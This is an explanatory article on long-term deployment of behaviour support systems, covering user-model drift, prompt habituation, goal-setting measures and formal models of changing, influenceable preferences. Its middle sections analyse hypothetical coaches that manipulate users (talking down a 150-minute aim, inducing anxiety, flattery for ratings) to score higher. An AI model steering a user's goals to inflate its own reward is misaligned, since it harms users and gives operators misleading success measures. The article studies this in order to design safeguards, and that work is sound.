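# Running behaviour support systems over the long term: how their effects on users build up and how to correct them

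## What behaviour support systems are and how they come to misfit their users

A behaviour support system is software that helps people behave as they wish to by giving advice, reminders, coaching or recommendations. People use such systems to exercise more, eat better, sleep regular hours or take their medicine on time. Researchers often call them "behaviour change support systems", and a standard definition excludes software that works through deception, coercion or inducements. Chen (2026) explains in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that the support can arrive by text message, email, phone call, website or app, and usually relies on known techniques such as goal setting, self-monitoring and action planning. Some of these techniques have good evidence. Chen cites an analysis of 122 programmes for healthy eating and physical activity,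 in which those that combined self-monitoring with goal setting and feedback changed behaviour more than those that did not.

A technique that works on average can still be wrong for a particular person, and one that suits them in the first week can stop suiting them by the tenth month. Many of the difficulties of long-term use come from this change over time.

### Three systems

A rule-based reminder app stores facts and if-then rules. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. The app's facts include that the user wants one workout a day and that it is not raining. Its rules are assumptions that hold unless something contradicts them. One rule is to suggest a run if it is not raining, and another is to suggest the rowing machine if there is no reason not to. On a dry day both rules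 apply, but the user wants only one workout. The app therefore builds two possible conclusions, one for each activity, and chooses between them using a ranking of the user's preferences. This user prefers running, so the app recommends the run. A developer can trace a bad suggestion back to the fact, rule or ranking that produced it.

A fitness app with a recommender feed, by contrast, might open on a scrolling list of workouts, recipes and articles. The software scores each item by how likely this user is to tap it, finish it or return the next day, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The scores come from what this user and many others did before, rather than from rules someone wrote, and the user may never have stated a goal.

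The third system is a conversational coach built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental chat feature that Google ran in its Fitbit app from October 2024 to February 2025. It answered questions about a user's sleep, activity and heart rate, and kept nothing from one chat to the next. The expanded version, Ask Coach, writes short memories of the user. "I love bananas" and "Wow, bananas are awesome!" both become "Likes bananas". The software deactivates a memory when a newer one contradicts it, and filters out memories past a reasonable expiry date.

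### The cycle of support

All three systems run the same loop. The software observes something about the user, updates its record, chooses a piece of support (or sends nothing), and then observes what the user does next.

The user model, the record in the middle of the loop, is whatever the system records or infers about a person's goals, values, habits and circumstances. The reminder app stores it as readable facts and rankings, the feed mostly as numbers, and the coach as short sentences. The system gets some of this information by asking the user and infers the rest. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Alignment Dialogues* that inference is particularly weak here because behavioural data reflect what a person did in the past, while someone who signs up for support wants to do something else. For example, six months of evenings on the sofa are poor evidence that a person wants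 to keep spending evenings that way.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) defines terms for the step where the system chooses. A decision point is a moment when support might be useful. A decision rule links what the system can observe at that moment, such as the weather or the user's location, to one of the available options, which often include doing nothing.

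Qian and colleagues also distinguish the proximal outcome, which is the response soon after a piece of support, from the distal outcome, which is the lasting result the support is meant to produce. Their main example is HeartSteps, a project to help sedentary adults move more, which sends suggestions to walk for two to five minutes or to move for a minute or two. A proximal outcome of such a suggestion could be steps in the next 30 minutes, while the distal outcome is long-term physical activity. The designer's assumption that the first leads to the second can fail, for example if a person walks after the prompt but then sits for longer in the evening.

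Engagement means use of the system, such as opening the app, answering a message or filling in a survey. Some projects use it as their proximal outcome. *Estimating Time-Varying Direct and Indirect Causal Excursion Effects with Longitudinal Binary Outcomes* (2022) describes a trial in which JOOL Health tested whether a push notification with a tailored health message made people more likely to engage with its app. Engagement is easy to record, but it is weak evidence that health behaviour improved.

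Researchers can test whether a prompt has an effect by running a micro-randomised trial. At each decision point, software randomly decides whether to send the participant a prompt, often hundreds or thousands of times over the trial. Researchers then compare the moments with and without a prompt to see whether it raised the proximal outcome, and in what circumstances. For safety, the software does not randomise at every moment. For example, it sends no activity suggestion while a participant is driving.

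A bandit algorithm builds similar experimentation into everyday operation. It repeatedly picks an action, sees the result (the "reward") and shifts towards what works, while still trying alternatives now and then. Reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods, which can also take account of how an action now affects rewards later. Such a method tries to maximise the expected value of a sum such as

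r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. A simple bandit in effect sets γ to zero. To see the difference, suppose that a prompt gains 100 steps today but annoys the user enough to cost 10 steps on every later day. The bandit records a gain of 100. With γ at 0.95 per day, the later losses add up to 10 × 19 = 190, so the whole sum is −90 and the prompt does more harm than good.

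Looking further ahead does not help if the reward is wrong. Drawing on roughly 40 earlier studies, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* that health systems based on reinforcement learning adjust to short-term signals but often assume that the user's goals stay the same.

### Where misfit comes from

*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) uses a fictional user to explain how a system's support can stop fitting the person it supports, which the paper calls misalignment. John is a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure whose doctor wants him to exercise and eat less salt and oil. He first tells the system how he would like to exercise, and it settles into a weekly plan of running on Mondays, cycling on Thursdays and home fitness on Saturdays.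 After a while the plan bores him. He still wants to exercise, but with swimming and yoga added and in a less predictable order, while the system keeps reminding him of the old plan.

Chen and colleagues make three comparisons. The first is between the support and what the user needs or wants. For example, John gets a reminder to run when a suggestion to swim would serve him better. The second is between the user model and the user's picture of himself. The system lists three activities for John, while his own list now has five. The third is between what the user does and what he wants to do. John may skip Monday's run even though he still wants to be fit.

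Chen and colleagues use the match between support and needs as their main test because the software has no direct access to John's picture of himself and so cannot check the user model against it. The software can detect skipped sessions, but these could mean that John needs more help, that he needs different help, or that his goals have changed. In their script, the system first infers that John has lost his motivation, and he has to correct it. They propose to settle such questions through an alignment dialogue, a conversation in which system and user establish whether the support still fits.

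The main test is difficult to apply when what John wants conflicts with what he needs, because the definition covers both. If he wants to stay on the sofa one evening but needs to walk for his blood pressure, any advice will be wrong on one count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but leave open which should take priority.

As for causes, they name three. The system's reasoning may be faulty, so that it draws a bad suggestion from good information. The user model may have been wrong from the start. Or something may have changed since the system built it, and this last cause divides again according to what changed:

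- The context, meaning circumstances outside the person. It rains on a running day, or John has a birthday party and wants pizza and cake.
- The user's internal state, such as mood, stress or physical condition. John comes home exhausted from the office and does not want to run.
- The desired behaviour. John no longer wants the schedule he asked for.

In practice, the main difference between rain or tiredness and a change in what the user wants is that rain and tiredness usually pass. The data from a single day look the same in either case. A system that rewrites its user model after every rainy or tiring day will soon have a bad model, while one that treats a lasting change as a passing mood will keep sending the wrong reminders.

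An app can misinterpret a refusal even when the user gives a reason. Wolff and colleagues list several faults that could explain the refusal "I don't want to go running because it is raining". The app may not have detected the rain, or it may lack the user's preference to avoid running in the rain where possible, or it may lack a strict rule against ever running in the rain. Each fault needs a different repair, and the wrong one causes problems later. For example, if the app adds the strict rule for a user who merely dislikes getting wet, it will never again suggest a run in light drizzle.

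This framework is conceptual, and the evidence behind it is thin. Chen and colleagues discussed six scenarios with 13 people, whose average age was 26 and who read the scripts while imagining themselves as John. The discussions showed that people recognise these situations and have strong opinions about how software should handle them, but not how often each cause occurs in real use. Chen acknowledges that all the studies in the thesis relied on simulated or imagined situations.

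### What changes over a year

On the first day, the quality of a user model depends mostly on the questions the system asked. After that, the model improves as the system gathers more evidence about the person, but it also gets worse as more of that evidence goes out of date.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI support for mental health, cites findings that people disclose more to a chatbot as they come to trust it, and that the context it accumulates can make its health advice more effective. The paper also warns that each use of this context is another chance to misread what the user needs. Developers have few ways to measure that risk. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), people update, correct and withdraw information about themselves over long periods of use, but existing tests of long-term memory mostly check whether a model can retrieve what it was told.

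Field experience with the Fitbit feature does not fill the gap. Its staged deployment to more than 13,000 people revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. But the experiment lasted less than five months, and the version they used had no lasting memory that could become outdated.

"Change" is also too broad a word for what happens over a year, because four separate things can change.

The most obvious cause of misfit is that the person changes. If John injures a knee, moves to night shifts or tires of running, a user model that was once correct becomes wrong. This is usually called drift.

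A person's response to support can change even when nothing else about them does. People notice the hundredth identical reminder less than the first, an effect known as habituation. The user model may still be fully accurate, and correcting it would not help.

The system itself also changes. In 2026 Google replaced the whole Fitbit app with a new one, Google Health, which has an AI coach, and then issued several updates within about two months. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, found it much improved by August but complained that the AI still retained too much and gave users too little control over their data. Anyone who had started with the Fitbit app that winter was by then using a different product, whether or not they had wanted to switch. A learning system also changes between releases, because every new observation shifts its estimates.

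Finally, the system may change the person, often as intended. Someone who has become a regular runner with the help of prompts no longer needs a beginner's prompts, so the system's model of that user becomes out of date. Drawing on earlier literature, Lin and colleagues warn that constant direction, or a chatbot that affirms whatever the user says, may also gradually erode autonomy and encourage dependence. They add that existing systems rarely keep track of such cumulative effects, but they did not measure the erosion or dependence themselves.

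The four are easy to confuse. Suppose John acts on half of his walking prompts in January but only one in ten in September. He may have hurt his knee. He may have stopped noticing the prompts. An update may have moved them to a time when he is driving home. Or the app may have helped him start walking before breakfast, so he now dismisses the prompts because he has already walked. The engagement figures would be identical in all four cases, but in the last case the falling response is a sign that the support worked.

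A steady response can also be misleading. In one scenario by Chen and colleagues, the system advises John to cycle to work for his health. He follows the advice consistently, but he does so because cycling is better for the environment than driving, so the support suits him only by accident. When a new bus stop opens in front of his house, he stops cycling, because the bus is more convenient and is also better for the environment than a car. A system that attributes this to waning commitment might send him more messages about health, which was never his reason for cycling.

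This case does not fit the framework well. Chen and colleagues treat the match between support and needs as the broadest of their three comparisons, which includes the other two. But as long as John cycles, the support matches his needs even though the user model is wrong about him. A system that checks only whether its advice suits the user, or whether the user follows it, will not detect the error.

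Long deployments expose such errors because a wrong model and a right one give the same advice until something changes, such as a bus stop opening, a colleague offering a lift or the user changing jobs. Nobody has measured how often such events happen, but if the chance were, for illustration, 5% a month, the error would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for two months, 54% for a year and 16% for three years. At a similar rate, an eight-week trial would most likely end with the mistake still in place and John's record of following advice close to perfect.

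## Choosing an aim when the user's goals will change

A learning system needs a measure of success to learn from, and its operators need one to judge it by. Both measures can become inaccurate over a year, because the user's goals may change and the software may help change them.

"Helping people behave as they wish to" could mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, and they lead to different behaviour even for a simple request. Suppose a user types "remind me to run every day" into an app:

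- Instructions. The app sends a reminder every day, including the day the user has a fever.
- Expressed intentions. The app works out what the user meant and skips the day with the fever.
- Revealed preferences. The app goes by behaviour. This user only ever runs on Sundays, so it sends reminders on Sundays.
- Informed preferences. The app does what the user would ask for if they were rational and well informed, which might be three runs a week with rest days in between.
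- Interests. The app does what is objectively best for the user. That might be strength training, which they never mentioned.
- Values. The app does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If the user puts family first, it might stay silent during dinner.

### Five possible aims after a year

A team has good reason to watch engagement, because an app cannot help people who do not open it. But engagement is what Gabriel calls a revealed preference. Gabriel points out that many different sets of wishes can explain the same behaviour, and that people often choose things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction or impatience. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it. After a year, engagement can even be a misleading measure of success. A team that maximises it will count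 a user who cannot plan a walk without the app as a success, and will count it as a loss when John walks before breakfast without being prompted.

The immediate response to a prompt, such as steps in the next 30 minutes, is closer to the behaviour that matters, and it provides plenty of data. At five prompts a day, one user produces 1,825 responses a year, compared with perhaps two blood pressure readings at the doctor's. But the measure covers only two and a half hours of each day. Software that learns only from this measure gets no extra reward when a user forms a habit instead of waiting for prompts.

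A stated goal, such as 150 active minutes a week, has the user's explicit approval and, unlike past behaviour, can describe a change the person wants to make. Stated goals can go out of date, though perhaps less often than one would expect. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described, about 22 months earlier, how they wanted an AI model to behave. When shown their old answer, 488 of 530 people (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. The question was about chatbots rather than exercise, and the figure may overstate how stable preferences are, because agreeing with an old answer is easier than writing a new one. It is still a reason not to assume that every goal expires within a year.

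People's answers can also vary when their goal has not changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others varied more or less at random.

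An app that asks about goals would have the same problem, although choosing an exercise target is very different from choosing between patients. Suppose that a user's answer to "is this still your aim?" is wrong by chance 10% of the time. Twelve monthly check-ins would then have a 72% chance of producing at least one false change of goal. If the app changed the goal only after getting the same new answer twice in a row, the chance would fall to about 10%. Users whose goals really had changed would wait an extra month, so the rule needs an exception for injury and illness.

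Some goals are poor from the start. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. A user who has lived with back pain for ten years might aim for 20 minutes because they no longer expect more.

Long-term health or wellbeing avoids that problem, since it does not depend on what the user has learned to expect. It corresponds to Gabriel's "interests", and Gabriel argues that people disagree less about the core of wellbeing than about what it is rational to want. But health changes slowly and for many reasons, so a learning algorithm gets little usable feedback from it. Aiming for health also risks paternalism, since a new parent, for example, may reasonably trade some fitness for sleep. Gabriel's list of what makes up wellbeing includes autonomy and social relationships as well as physical health, so a system that tracks only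 weight and blood pressure measures only part of wellbeing.

Values tend to outlast goals. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use to make choices that are not merely means to something else, and notes that people often treat goals as strategies for pursuing values. For example, someone may aim to run 150 minutes a week to keep up with their grandchildren. If a knee injury rules out running, the goal has to change, but the reason for it remains and the app can look for another way to serve it. But values are hard to measure, and vague ones are easy to reinterpret. An app that has recorded "family comes first" could use it to justify almost any amount of exercise, including none.

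A sensible arrangement is to learn from a fast measure and judge the service by a slow one. This does not solve the deeper problem that the software can influence some of the measures used to judge it.

### When the software can change the goal

Consider two automated coaches and a user who aims for 150 active minutes a week. The score is the user's active minutes divided by the aim, capped at 1.

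Coach A keeps the user's aim of 150 minutes of exercise and gets the user to 120, which scores 0.8. Coach B persuades the user that 60 minutes is a more realistic aim, and the user does 60 minutes and is satisfied. Coach B scores 1.0 against the new aim but 0.4 against the old one. If the software calculates its reward from the current aim, Coach B gets the higher reward, although its user does half as much exercise as Coach A's.

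Persuasion may lose the system points at first, but over a long deployment it makes up the loss. Suppose that Coach B spends the first week arguing about the aim and scores zero. After five weeks the two coaches are level at 4.0 points each, but after a year Coach B has 51 points and Coach A has 41.6. In this example, a system that plans five weeks ahead gains nothing by manipulating the user into lowering the aim, while one that plans for a year gains 9.4 points.

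If the team keeps scoring against the original 150 minutes, it can reward a coach for making an injury worse. Suppose the user injured a knee and a physiotherapist set a limit of 60 minutes, which became the new aim. A coach that pushes the user to 120 minutes still scores 0.8 against the original aim, while one that respects the limit scores 0.4. Scoring against the new aim does not fully fix this, because the score has a maximum of 1 and 120 minutes would also count as a perfect week. The team would need to record 60 as a ceiling as well as a target.

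In both stories, the aim falls from 150 minutes to 60 and the user does 60 minutes, which scores 1.0 against the new aim and 0.4 against the old one. To tell the stories apart, the team has to know why the aim changed.

### A formal model of changing wishes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov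 Decision Process (DR-MDP).

The total score over n steps is then a sum of terms of the form

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The difficulty is which θ to put in. It could be θ₀, the person at the start, or θₜ, the person at that moment, or θₙ, the person at the end. When no single way of acting is best by every θ that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

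One example is an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, is tired and scrolling on the couch. The trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which makes her energised. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these ratings even to times when she is tired. If the trainer adds up the ratings she gives at each step, leaving her alone for two steps earns 20, and nudging her twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 30 and nudging earns 100, so by this standard nudging is the best policy from three steps onwards.

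Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table shows what the trainer would do under each one over three or more steps if Diana starts out tired.

| Standard | Whose wishes count | Action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Diana's at each moment | Nudge | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Diana's at the end | Nudge | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Initial | Diana's at the start | Leave alone | Locks in early wishes |
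| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on improving her wishes beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | Diana's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her wishes develop | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Diana's now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Designers must know which set is right |
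| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no help from the system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This protects Diana from unwanted nudges, but it also rules out any change that she would dislike now and be glad of later, which is much of what people want from a trainer.

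Whether the trainer should nudge Diana is debatable, and Carroll and colleagues leave it open. But they constructed the example to be mathematically identical to a more sinister one, in which a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories that he doesn't want now but would want once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Because the numbers are the same, any formula based on them must allow both influences or neither. The team therefore has to judge for itself which influence is acceptable.

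A system scored by the user's initial wishes gains nothing by changing the standard, but it can still gain by changing the person. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This fully satisfies his original wishes, but Charlie now rates his days at −5 instead of −1, because he still misses his target and also worries about it. A fitness coach that keeps raising the target to get more exercise out of someone uses the same tactic. Even ParetoUD accepts the tactic in Charlie's case, probably because the anxiety comes with the new cognitive state, so a comparison that holds the cognitive state fixed leaves it out.

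Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help. A system that considers only the next step cannot plan to persuade someone gradually, but it will still serve clickbait, which scores well at once and reduces trust later. Planning further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, but it can also favour other kinds of influence, as with Coach B. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of wishes and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change.

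They also argue that common training methods already resemble some of these standards. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time standard. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the final one, and flattery is one documented way for a chatbot to get high ratings.

These toy examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what the person wants in every cognitive state and how those wishes change. A real coach would have to estimate all of this, which would make the problem harder.

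### Present wishes, earlier commitments or limits on influence

One response is to follow what the user wants now, which some writers call dynamic alignment. Static alignment keeps to what people wanted when the developers built or set up the system. Following present wishes deals with the knee injury immediately and respects the person who has to live with the advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied closely to people's past preferences becomes more misaligned as the environment changes. But the dynamic approach accepts whatever the user says today, including what Coach B persuaded them to say.

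The case for static alignment is that many people use behaviour support because they do not trust their future selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her first request achieved nothing, but if it always refuses, she can never change her mind. Carroll and colleagues call the extreme form of this problem reward lock-in, where the system works to keep a person as they were. Asking the person again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept them the same, they will give the same answer.

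When someone like Alice makes a commitment, the app can ask how she wants to be able to undo it, for example after a 24-hour wait, or at once for a medical reason. This compromise gives her some protection from an impulse without taking away her control.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a different approach. They argue that software inevitably shapes what people want, and that designers should therefore set limits on how it does so. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values, and they propose five constraints. The system should:

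- avoid increasing conflict between the layers
- leave the person able to endorse the outcome at the end
- keep its influence on their preferences within bounds
- avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate
- preserve their options when it is unsure what they want.

The limit on influence is the most relevant to the two coaches. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

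Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ with the system] and E[θₜ with the baseline]

E is the expected value. One rule caps Δ(t) at every step, and another caps its total over the whole period. Suppose θ is just the weekly aim in minutes. For the healthy user, who would otherwise have kept aiming at 150 minutes, Coach B creates a gap of 90 minutes. For the injured user the gap is zero, because the aim would have fallen to 60 minutes without any coach. This measure can therefore distinguish two cases that the scores cannot.

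Limiting how far an app moves a user's goals from what they would have been without it is difficult, because nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted. A team can, however, estimate the average by randomly giving some users a version that never discusses goals. The distance measure also ignores direction, so a coach that inspires an inactive person to aim for 90 minutes uses up as much of the allowance as one that talks a keen person down by 90. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when the existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. They also leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose, and they have not tested the constraints on users.

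*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning an assistant with the standards of its role rather than with one person's preferences. A good human coach does not quietly lower a client's target to improve their own record, or push someone to run on an injured knee. Role standards give sensible answers in both cases without an estimate of what the user would otherwise have wanted. They are less helpful when good coaches would disagree, for example about how hard to push Diana.

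Most behaviour support systems should probably follow the user's present wishes, subject to safety limits and to any commitments the user chose to make binding. They should probably also have separate rules that limit what they may try to persuade the user to want.

### Does the user's approval settle the matter?

One reply is that these concerns don't matter if users agree to the influence or are glad of it afterwards. The same idea appears in the debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. Sunstein (2024), who developed the theory with the economist Richard Thaler, restates their test that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and asks whether this means their judgement before or after the nudge.

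It is not enough that the user approves afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses an objection raised by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein. When a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, the person may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. Coach B easily passes a test of later approval, since its user is content with 60 minutes. The endorsement constraint in *Constructive Alignment* has the same weakness because it relies on the person's preferences at the end of the period, so it also needs the limit on influence.

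Consent given beforehand has a different problem, because someone who ticks a box to receive "personalised goals" has probably not considered that the app might lower their goals to improve its own score. They also cannot foresee everything that will happen to them in a year.

Carroll and colleagues report a stricter test from Pettigrew, which requires the user to approve of a change both before and after it happens. Coach B fails it, because the user who aimed at 150 minutes would have objected. In the injury case, the result depends on the question. In January, the user says no when asked whether they want their aim cut to 60 minutes, but yes when asked whether they would want it cut if they hurt a knee. The test works better when the team asks about rules and circumstances than when it asks about a particular number.

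This also suggests a way to help Diana. The stricter test blocks the nudge because her tired self rejects it, even though her energised self welcomes it. A real person also has calm moments, such as a Sunday afternoon spent planning her week, when she could decide whether she wants nudges on tired evenings. The trainer example includes no such moment, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about how one's own preferences should change.

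The wording of a question can influence the answer, even when the question is well timed. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Users will probably answer "would you like a more realistic goal?" differently from "do you want to drop 90 of your 150 minutes?" If the software learns its wording from the score, it will tend to learn wording that lowers the aim.

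A user's approval sometimes can't be used to choose between aims. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that for some life-changing decisions, people might be happy with their choice either way. For example, a user might be equally glad to have become a marathon runner or to have kept Saturdays free for friends. The app then has no good reason to push in either direction.

### What to write down before launch

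A team should settle the following points in writing while it still has no results to defend.

1. **The lasting outcome.** State what the service is supposed to improve, how the team will measure it and when. For an exercise app this could be weekly active minutes from a wearable device at six and twelve months, together with a short wellbeing questionnaire.
2. **The learning signal.** State what the algorithm treats as reward, why the team expects it to lead to the lasting outcome, and what result would show that it does not.
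3. **Who may change the aim.** The user should be able to change it at any time. The software may ask about it at fixed intervals, in wording that a person wrote and approved, and should earn no reward from the answer.
4. **The record of changes.** Keep the original aim, every later aim, the reason for each change and who suggested it. Report scores against both the original and the current aim. A result of 0.4 and 1.0 should prompt someone to read the reason.
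5. **Safety limits.** Set ceilings as well as targets, and say which medical events override the aim immediately.
6. **Limits on influence.** Choose the comparison group and decide how far users' average aims may move away from it before the team investigates. Treat upward and downward movements separately, because a coach can do harm by raising a target too.
7. **Commitments.** Let users decide in advance how they can cancel a promise to themselves, and keep a quick way out for emergencies.
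8. **Conflicts between wants and needs.** Say which has priority and in what circumstances. For example, the user's wishes might decide how much they exercise, while a doctor's limit decides the maximum.
9. **Falling use.** Decide how to distinguish a user who has given up from one who no longer needs the app, and make sure that no one's bonus depends on keeping the second kind of user.

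## Timing and rationing support so that it keeps working

Once a team has settled what its service is for, it has to decide how often the service should contact people. Each prompt may help, but it can also make the next one less effective.

Users respond less to a prompt as it is repeated (habituation), and some of the lost response returns after a break (recovery). Prompts also burden users by taking their attention and sometimes annoying them. Habituation and burden call for different remedies. A user who has habituated to a walking prompt may still read the weekly report, and new wording may regain their attention. A user who finds the app a burden may stop answering its surveys, stop wearing the activity tracker or turn off notifications. Rewording the prompts doesn't reduce that burden, because each one still interrupts the user.

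Burden is easy to miss because it may show only much later. Suppose each prompt carries a 0.2% chance that the user turns notifications off for good. The effect would be hard to detect in a week of data. After a year, though, 52% of people prompted every day would have turned notifications off, compared with 31% of those prompted every second day.

An algorithm that maximises the immediate response does not account for these drawbacks, so it keeps sending prompts as long as each one adds a few steps.

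### A prompt worth 200 steps

Suppose a prompt to go for a walk adds 200 steps when it is fresh. Each time the app sends the prompt, its freshness falls to 70% of what it was. On each day the app doesn't send it, the prompt regains 30% of the freshness it still lacks.

If the app sends the prompt every day, the prompt adds 200 steps on the first day, 140 on the second, 98 on the third, and so on. The total never exceeds 200 ÷ 0.3, or about 667 steps, however many years the app runs.

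Sending a prompt every second day works better. If freshness is f when the app sends the prompt, it drops to 0.7f and then recovers over the rest day to 0.49f + 0.3. In the long run, f is the same at every prompt, so f = 0.49f + 0.3, which gives f ≈ 0.59. Each prompt then adds 118 steps, or an average of 59 a day. The table compares this schedule with others, including two in which the app decides at random each day.

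| Schedule | Freshness when sent, long run | Extra steps per day, long run | Total in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0% | 0 | 667 |
| 90% chance each day | 10% | 18 | 7,100 |
| 50% chance each day | 50% | 50 | 18,400 |
| Every second day | 59% | 59 | 21,700 |
| Every third day | 78% | 52 | 19,000 |
| Every fourth day | 86% | 43 | 15,900 |

A six-day pilot would wrongly favour daily sending, which adds 588 steps over that period, compared with 495 for sending every second day. By day 14, sending every second day has added 984 steps and daily sending 662.

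A short-sighted learner, which counts only today's response, never learns this. On a rest day in the every-second-day schedule, when freshness is at 41%, an extra prompt would add 82 steps. It would also leave the prompt less fresh for the rest of the schedule, which would reduce the step count by 60 tomorrow, 29 two days after that, 14 two days later, and about 118 in total. The learner counts only the gain of 82, so it sends the prompt. It does the same every day, even on day 11 of daily sending, when the prompt adds only six steps. Giving it the exact freshness would not change its choice, because it sends whenever a prompt adds any steps that day.

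One fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each prompt. With a penalty of 100 steps, the same short-sighted learner sends a prompt only when freshness is above 50%, and it settles into sending one every second day. Any penalty between about 83 and 117 steps produces the same schedule. With real users, nobody knows the right penalty in advance.

Some deployed systems already use repairs of this kind. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that most learning systems in digital health aim at fairly immediate outcomes. Others, including the Personalized HeartSteps algorithm from 2020, allow for later effects by adjusting the reward or adding information to the algorithm's inputs. One useful input is the recent dose, a running average of past prompts that gives older ones less weight. Given the dose,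 an algorithm can learn that a prompt works poorly after a week of many prompts, but it won't hold back today to benefit next week unless its objective also counts later effects.

### The ROGUE model

A more thorough approach is to build habituation into the model of the user. The ROGUE bandit (short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy") dates from 2020, and Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, extend it. In an ordinary bandit, each option has a fixed average reward. In ROGUE, each option also has a hidden state that changes depending on whether the app chose that option. In the linear version,

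xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·πₜ + K

expected reward = C·xₜ + D·θ

where xₜ is the option's state at decision t, πₜ is 1 if the app chose the option and 0 if it did not, and θ is the part of the option's effect that never changes. A, B, C, D and K are constants. The 200-step prompt is a special case with A = 0.7, B = −0.3, K = 0.3, C = 200 and no permanent effect.

The app cannot observe the state. It sees only step counts, which vary for many other reasons, so it has to estimate both x and θ from them. Li and colleagues do this with Thompson sampling, a bandit method that chooses options in proportion to how likely they are to be best. Their version, ROGUE-TS, repeats four steps:

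1. For every option, it keeps a range of plausible values for θ and the current state, with a probability for each.
2. It draws one pair of values at random for each option and calculates the reward they imply.
3. It chooses the option with the highest calculated reward and observes what the user does.
4. It corrects its estimates for the chosen option, then moves the states of all options forward by one step.

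An option the app has never tried has a wide range of plausible values, so the method sometimes draws a high one for it, and this keeps the method exploring. The last step lets the algorithm raise its estimate of a prompt's freshness after a quiet week, without sending the prompt to check.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, which is the total reward it misses compared with an oracle that knows the true parameters. Apart from a small logarithmic factor, regret after T decisions grows no faster than T to the power ¾, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. However, halving the guaranteed average loss takes 16 times as many decisions. At one decision a day, the loss guaranteed after one month would be halved only after 16 months.

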